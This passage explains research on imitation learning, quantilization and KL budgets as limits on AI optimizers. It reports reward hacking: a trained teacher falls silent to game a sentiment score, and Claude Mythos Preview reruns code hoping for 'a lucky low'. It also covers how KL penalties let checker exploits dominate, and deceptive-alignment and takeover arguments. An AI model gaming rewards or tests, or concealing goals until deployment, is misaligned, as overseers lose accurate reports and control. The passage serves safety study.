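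### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model has this weakness. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, to play a student in a dialogue. A second copy, which they trained further with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each dialogue ended after 256 tokens.

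The usual fixed penalty per token did not work well. It was either too weak to matter once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the teacher a hard KL budget for the whole dialogue, which it could use on any token. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

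The 20-nat teachers learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral (0.5). Empty replies take up very few tokens, so a silent dialogue fits many more replies. The teachers used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat teachers' budget was too small for all of this, but they still used most of it on empty replies. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the dialogues without increasing the budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat ones.

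GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A policy that always falls silent can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model gives silence a probability of at least e^−10, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student, so they conclude that the trained teacher is further from people than from the base model. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Web text may contain transcripts with missing lines, in which case Mixtral might have been accurately imitating bad data.

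The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can, with little penalty, switch a predictive model to simple behaviour and keep it there. In the theorem, a policy is simple *because* it is optimal, since a short program can find it by searching for high reward. The experiment did not test this step, because silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. The dialogues also did not involve an unprecedented event.

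### Why a KL budget is weaker than a ratio bound

Even with a perfect imitator, a KL budget gives little protection against rare disasters. If an event has base probability p, raising its probability to x costs at least

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) nats.

With p at one in a billion and a KL budget of 10 nats, x can be as high as 0.52. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 nats has q = e^−10, so it can make the event at most about 22,000 times more likely, which raises its probability to 0.0022%. The KL budget allows a much larger increase because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

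*Chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms, lies in between. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes using it in place of KL divergence because it penalizes large departures from the base more heavily. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows, with the chi-squared limit set to the value for the same quantilizer:

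| Base probability | KL budget of 10 nats | Chi-squared limit | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

Some other measures are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on this distance would let an optimizer give a 1% probability to a plan that the human would never consider. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the human has zero probability of taking.

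In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when a proxy reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can reach any proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy while doing no more real good. This is possible because the KL divergence depends on only the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raises an action's probability. For example, suppose an action scores a million and has a base probability of one in a billion. Taking it once in 100,000 choices adds 10 points to the average score but less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence.

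The two open reward models they examined did not appear to have this problem. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A cap on the reward also prevents this failure, but would not prevent the one Cohen and colleagues describe, since their utilities already lie between 0 and 1.

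A ratio bound does not solve the problem of a learned imitator either. The proof of the negative theorem shows that the reward-seeking policy already satisfies such a bound, since it makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. If Mixtral gives silence a probability of one in 22,000 and silence gets the highest reward, a quantilizer with q set to that probability would also be silent every time. Its guarantee would hold relative to Mixtral but not to a human teacher.

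### Building on a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. While the true model is in the top set, these probabilities are never higher than the human's. A smaller base probability makes every log-ratio larger, so

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ human).

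A policy that stays within a budget measured against the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within that budget measured against the human. A ratio bound also carries over. If the policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the human does.

The drawback is frequent refusal. In the earlier example of a trader with one true and one false model, the pessimistic imitator gives the ruinous trade a probability of 0.1% and the ordinary one 10%. Trading exactly as the human does would use 2.3 nats against this base, so an optimizer with a budget of 1 nat would have to leave some choices to the human. Because Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the query probability shrinks towards zero, Cohen and colleagues expect the need for help to decline. They also concede that staying near human behaviour limits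 what a superhuman system could achieve. The repair does not remove the weakness of KL budgets, so a disaster that the human would cause once in a billion choices could still become likely. Only actions that the human has zero probability of taking stay ruled out.

Cohen and colleagues could not test such an imitator because they had no practical way to build one. An ensemble of models could stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

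*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents the closest method that already runs on real models. Its algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. It draws an output from a random model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability of returning each output is the lowest probability any model assigns to it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that the set of models is fixed and the algorithm abstains instead of making a query. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

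Kalai and colleagues tested this with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an unsafe image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. This was an easy test, because the unsafe source gave zero probability to the other sources' images. The main obstacle for language models is that even safe ones may give each other's long answers very little probability, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, and the risk can add up over repeated use.

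*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea to sequences of actions. Its imitator uses an ensemble of policies to decide when to stop, and the size of the ensemble depends on the tolerances the designers choose, not on how many policies are possible. Other work makes the reward pessimistic rather than the imitator. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unusual responses in best-of-N sampling. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary learned reward but was unnecessary with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic-reward methods lack the direct comparison with a human's action probabilities.

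*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns the idea behind the negative theorem into a safeguard. The agent normally maximizes reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible for them to fall as low as −L. When something new happens, a short program can predict a reward of −L from then on, and no past data can refute that prediction. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the agent's expected reward below a threshold, and a trusted mentor takes over.

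Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the number of bits needed to describe E and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L. They also prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor. But the agent is not computable, it avoids harmless new achievements along with harmful ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

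### How current models differ from the theorems' assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues still write in the published version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a purely predictive base. But some recent training methods have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained a model to reason without the penalty, and Yu and colleagues removed it because, they argued, a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

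Where a penalty remains, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common weight for tasks with automatically checkable answers. Suppose responses that exploit a particular fault in the checker get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. If the penalty applies to the KL divergence of the whole response, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^25, or about 70 billion. An exploit with a base probability of one in a billion would then make up about 99% of responses. With a weight of 1, its odds would rise less than threefold.

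A real training run might never find that exploit, because the model learns from responses it actually produces. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, makes a related argument for why language models seem less prone to bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. Common training methods make small changes at each update and reinforce actions that have already worked, so a model is unlikely to jump to a strange plan unless similar plans have succeeded before. But many small updates can still move a model far from its base. One reply adds that a KL penalty mostly keeps the sentences natural, and that a model could write fluent paragraphs concluding that it should game the reward.

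Developers look for such behaviour in current models. An Anthropic system card from April 2026 has sections on monitoring behaviour during training and on evaluations for reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model sometimes reran unchanged code to try to get a better measurement, and one of its notes read "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". Frontier models like this one are first trained on text by a great many people, not by a trusted demonstrator, so even a strict ratio bound would only keep them close to a base model that nobody has vouched for.

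## Arguments about superhuman speed, many copies and amplification

An imitator that works exactly as well and as fast as one person has limited uses, so its developers would probably want to run it faster, run many copies of it, or combine it with an optimizer. Neither main theorem covers these cases directly. Taylor's is about a single choice, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's is about one imitator that takes the place of one demonstrator. Some of the consequences follow from simple arithmetic, but most are inferred from the theorems rather than proved in either paper.

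### Many choices in a row

Suppose a bookkeeper could steal from a company in six steps, such as adding a supplier and approving an invoice. At each point, a human has a 10% chance of taking the next step for ordinary reasons, so a human completes all six once in a million times. If each step makes up the top tenth by proxy utility, a system that quantilizes every step at q = 0.1 always completes the theft. A system that quantilizes the whole plan once at q = 0.1 completes it at most ten times as often as a human would, or once in 100,000 times.

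Quantilizing each of n steps separately can make a plan up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it would be under imitation. To keep that factor at 10, a system would have to use q = 0.68 at each of six steps, or q = 0.998 at each of 1,000, which is hardly different from imitation. Quantilizing the whole plan once, at the same q, is safer but gains less. If the six steps have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one point, quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 raises the total by 10.5 points on average, while quantilizing the whole plan raises it by 4.3. The ratio between the two gains is the square root of the number of steps.

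MIRI mentions repeated games as a weak point. To handle them, Taylor assumes that the games are independent and that the total score and total hidden cost are sums over the separate games. The expected cost of each game is then at most 1/q times the human's, so the same bound holds for the total. The six-step theft violates the assumption that costs add up, because no single step has a hidden cost and all the harm comes from the combination.

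Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to Markov decision processes, in which a system moves among a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden cost is a penalty attached to each state, which adds up over time with the same discounting as the reward. If k is again the ceiling on the demonstrator's expected hidden cost, a policy P guarantees

expected reward − k × max over states s of Z_P(s)/Z_D(s),

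where Z_P(s) is the discounted share of time that P spends in state s, and Z_D(s) is the demonstrator's share. The ratio bound thus applies to time spent in states and not to whole histories. If the demonstrator spends 0.1% of the time in some state, a ratio of 10 lets the policy spend 1% there, however many steps it takes. With a constant discount rate, the best policy needs to look only at the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. But the designers must know how actions change the state, and the state must record everything that matters to the cost. In the bookkeeping example, it would have to include how many of the six steps the system had already taken.

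### Trees of imitators

Paul Christiano's HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH") is an idealized scheme in which ordinary people together do superhuman work. A person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who may pass parts to further copies, and so on. Each copy does a modest amount of thinking, but the whole tree could do far more than one person. Because we can't copy people, an AI version would replace every person in the tree with an imitator. Safety researchers call this kind of scheme *amplification*.

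Small errors can compound in such a tree. If the imitator makes each answer at most (1 + e) times as likely as the human would, an outcome of the whole tree can become up to (1 + e)^N times as likely over N calls, or about exp(eN). With 1,000 calls, that factor is about 21,000 if e is 1% and 2.7 if e is 0.1%. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano noted that HCH may need e to be as low as 1/N, and guessed that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 1/e. If so, an imitator for a tree of a million calls would need roughly a million queries or more, though developers could then reuse it for many questions.

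Cohen thought such accuracy was achievable but had not proved it. The closest proved bound had a constant factor of around 40 and depended on the prior weight of the true model. Cohen was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

The exponential factor is a worst case that applies to outcomes requiring many calls to go a particular way. If a single bad answer is enough for a disaster, and the calls do not affect one another's questions, the expected number of bad answers rises only by a factor of 1 + e. Real trees fall between these cases because each answer affects the other copies' inputs.

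The pessimistic imitator also allows a stricter arrangement, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not discuss, where the whole tree stops as soon as any call would require a query. While the true model is in its top set, the imitator never gives an answer of its own more probability than the human would. No completed set of answers is then more likely than it would be with real humans, however large N is. However, with a query probability of 1.5% per call, a tree of 1,000 calls would finish only about once in 3.7 million attempts. For the tree to finish reasonably often, the query probability would have to fall to around 1/N.

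Even a perfect imitation would be only as safe as the tree of real humans it imitates, and Christiano thinks that this tree, HCH, is probably not aligned. Someone who answers a small technical question deep in the tree may not know what the final answer is for. There is at least a record of how often one careful person does harm, but there is none for a tree of a million people, because nobody has ever run one.

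### Speed and numbers

In the travel-agency simulation, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator queried the human on about 1.5% of steps. A system with that query rate running at 1,000 times human speed would make 15 queries in the time a human takes for one action. If it had to wait for each answer, 1,000 steps would take as long as 16 human actions, so its overall speed would be only about 62 times human speed. Faster hardware could not raise this above 67 times. If the system ran at 1,000 times human speed between queries, the query rate would have to fall to 0.1% for its overall speed to reach 500 times.

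The query rate should fall with experience, but the proved upper limit on the average query probability shrinks only with the cube root of the number of steps. Taking 1,000 times as many steps therefore reduces the limit tenfold, so a system that takes 1,000 times as many steps in a year could need 100 times as many answers.

The demonstrator's answers might also be worse. In the theorems, the demonstrator chooses an action based on the whole history, including everything the imitator has done since the last query. A person who works 1,000 times more slowly than the imitator cannot read all of that. The demonstrator could answer from a summary, but then the imitator would learn how a person acts on summaries, and the guarantee would be relative to a person acting that way.

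Many copies would create a similar queue, and extra demonstrators could shorten it. A worse problem is that if the copies use the same models, those models tend to disagree at the same moments in every copy, such as at the start of a financial crisis. The copies might then all stop and wait while other systems carried on. When Christiano raised this worry, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, rather than with trillions of robots under human oversight. This avoids the simultaneous queries at first, but the project would still have to work out the later arrangement.

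A guarantee per decision can also allow a lot of harm per year. Suppose a person makes 10,000 decisions a year and causes a serious accident once in a million decisions, or once a century. A thousand perfect copies running at 1,000 times the speed would make 10 billion decisions a year and cause 10,000 accidents, though each copy would be no more dangerous per decision than the person. Taylor's bound compares one choice with one choice, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's compares equal numbers of steps, so the extra accidents would not be a failure of imitation under either bound.

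The number of copies can also change the effect of each decision. One trader selling on bad news hardly moves the market, but a thousand copies selling in the same second could crash it. An environment that reacts to speed or numbers violates the fairness assumption that it makes no difference whether the imitator or the demonstrator acts. Kosoy noted more generally that a user's action and an AI's identical action are different physical events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Designers could make the comparison fair again by treating a thousand human traders as the demonstrator, but they would then need data on how a thousand like-minded traders behave together.

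### Better than the best human

As with the Sudoku solver, the ratio bound is weak for results that people almost never achieve. If a human would come up with a certain drug design once in 10^12 attempts, a quantilizer that finds it reliably may also cause 10^12 times as much hidden harm as the human. The bound keeps the chance of a disaster below 1% only if the human's chance per attempt is below 10^−14. Confirming that by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 × 10^14 attempts without a disaster, or nearly 40,000 for every person alive.

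Carey concludes in *When to use quantilization* that proposals to imitate human reasoning can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", which thinks as people do but faster, and not "quality-superintelligence", which thinks better. Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They propose an optimizer whose KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator is limited, and describe this as a roadmap to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", though not to "A+ performance".

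These views are compatible because Carey discusses imitation alone, while Cohen and colleagues add an optimizer. How much the optimizer can safely add depends on whether the demonstrator would never cause a disaster or would cause one very rarely. Always producing the one-in-10^12 drug design requires a KL divergence of 27.6 nats. A limit that allows this would also let the optimizer always cause a disaster that the demonstrator would cause with the same probability. If the demonstrator's probability of causing the disaster is exactly zero, no finite limit would let the optimizer cause it. Cohen and colleagues accordingly state their hope in terms of things that the demonstrators "never attempt to do".

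Staying close to human behaviour also rules out some good plans. A reward function can assign a high score to a cure for malaria even if the research involved steps that no human would have thought of, but a policy with a finite KL budget cannot take those steps.

### Could a pure imitator cause human extinction?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation without an optimizer on top. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to distinguish from any human, which an advanced imitator should not be. Anyone who predicts extinction from imitation therefore needs to explain carefully how the training would fail.

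This is compatible with the negative theorem about optimizers built on imitators, which Cohen and Hutter also worked on. Cohen and colleagues note that the simple but inhuman behaviour is fairly unlikely to appear when one only samples from the imitator.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the essay restating and answering six arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build, and Branwen thinks his scenario is plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

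| Argument | Origin | How imitation leads to disaster | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Good prediction needs a part that decides what to think about, and this part seizes resources to predict better | That part has no reason to model any effects outside the computation |
| Cartesian demon | Christiano, 2016 | The imitator suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies their deliberate "mistakes" | A hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply |
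| Simplicity of optimality | Krueger, 2019 | "Do X optimally" is simpler than "do X as a human would" | The imitator has to fit all the data, and no human has ever acted optimally in this sense |
| Character destiny | Branwen, 2022 | The imitator concludes that it is in a story about a superintelligence, and continues the story | A human author cannot write a plan that would work in the real world |
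| Rational subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Imitating human planning requires an internal planner, which plans to take control | The planner produces a plan, but nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | An agent inside the network imitates well during training and pursues its own goals afterwards | Training would wear the agent away |

The deceptive alignment argument matters most for the earlier debate about deceptive models, because it concerns neural networks and not an idealized Bayesian learner. In this argument, a network has two parts. One computes what a human would do, and the other is an agent with its own goals that decides whether to pass this answer on. During training the agent always passes it on, so the network predicts well and training provides no signal that would change the agent. After deployment, the agent starts to substitute its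 own choices.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent would need some elaborate beliefs. It would have to represent itself as part of a program on Earth whose current outputs affect its parameters and whose later outputs will affect the world. Training favours the agent only if it helps with the current prediction, which doesn't require representing anything beyond the next update.

They also argue that such an agent could not protect itself during training, when its only job is to say yes, which they say takes no ability. Each update adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, and the agent's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions. The agent cannot steer the updates, because it has only one acceptable choice. If the two parts share parameters, they expect the agent to fade, just as a network that learned to recognize both pictures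 and music would get worse at music if its developers went on training it only on pictures.

Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. Its weakest point may be the assumption that the updates change the agent at all. If some parameters affect only what the agent does after deployment, they don't affect predictions during training, so the usual updates would not change them. Other pressures, such as a general penalty on large parameters, might still remove them.

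### Objections to the essay

Vasco Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title. Matthew Barnett responded there, agreeing with its conclusion but finding the basic argument weak. Barnett argued that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do with that much power. Barnett expects imitators to be safe mainly because they will not be very powerful, but considers weakness a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

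Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth after a certain point, that they usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Grilo added that there would be many imitators to keep one another in check. Barnett accepted that imitators would probably avoid very large risks, but said it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent from others.

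Barnett's objection seems stronger for fast or numerous imitators than for one that works at human speed. A system that does a thousand years of work in a year could acquire a kind of power that no demonstrator has had. The theorems would still compare its behavior with what the demonstrator would do with that power, but nobody has observed a demonstrator in that position. The second half of Cohen and Hutter's argument is more convincing, since someone who wants to rule over people has little reason to want them all dead.

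The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want mass death or extinction, and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo answered that such groups could not afford the most powerful models, citing a cost of $630 million for Google's Gemini, and that the leading models would imitate people who mostly oppose extinction. This answer makes safety depend on who controls the most resources as well as on the training method. The formal guarantees have the same limitation, because an accurate imitation of a murderous person would satisfy them.

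Another objection is that pure imitation may not produce a system that keeps learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stopped its training at a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and trained an ordinary network on snapshots of its progress. Sceptics doubt that this network could continue the improvement to 3,500 with its parameters fixed. They see a person's gradual mastery of a new field, over months or years, as the same kind of process as AlphaZero's improvement.

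Developers could add another learning method, such as reinforcement learning, but the safety argument would no longer apply. For example, a Pac-Man AI trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it were then trained on the score alone.

Defenders of imitation reply that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. A language model can already learn within a conversation to some extent, and better methods might extend this over much longer periods without changing the training objective. The model could also write out a search as text, since a context window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 Go positions with estimates of their value.

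Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorems allow the demonstrator to learn, because each model's predictions can depend on the whole history. But once an imitator has worked out something no human knows, the demonstrator would have to learn it too before answering a query about what to do next.
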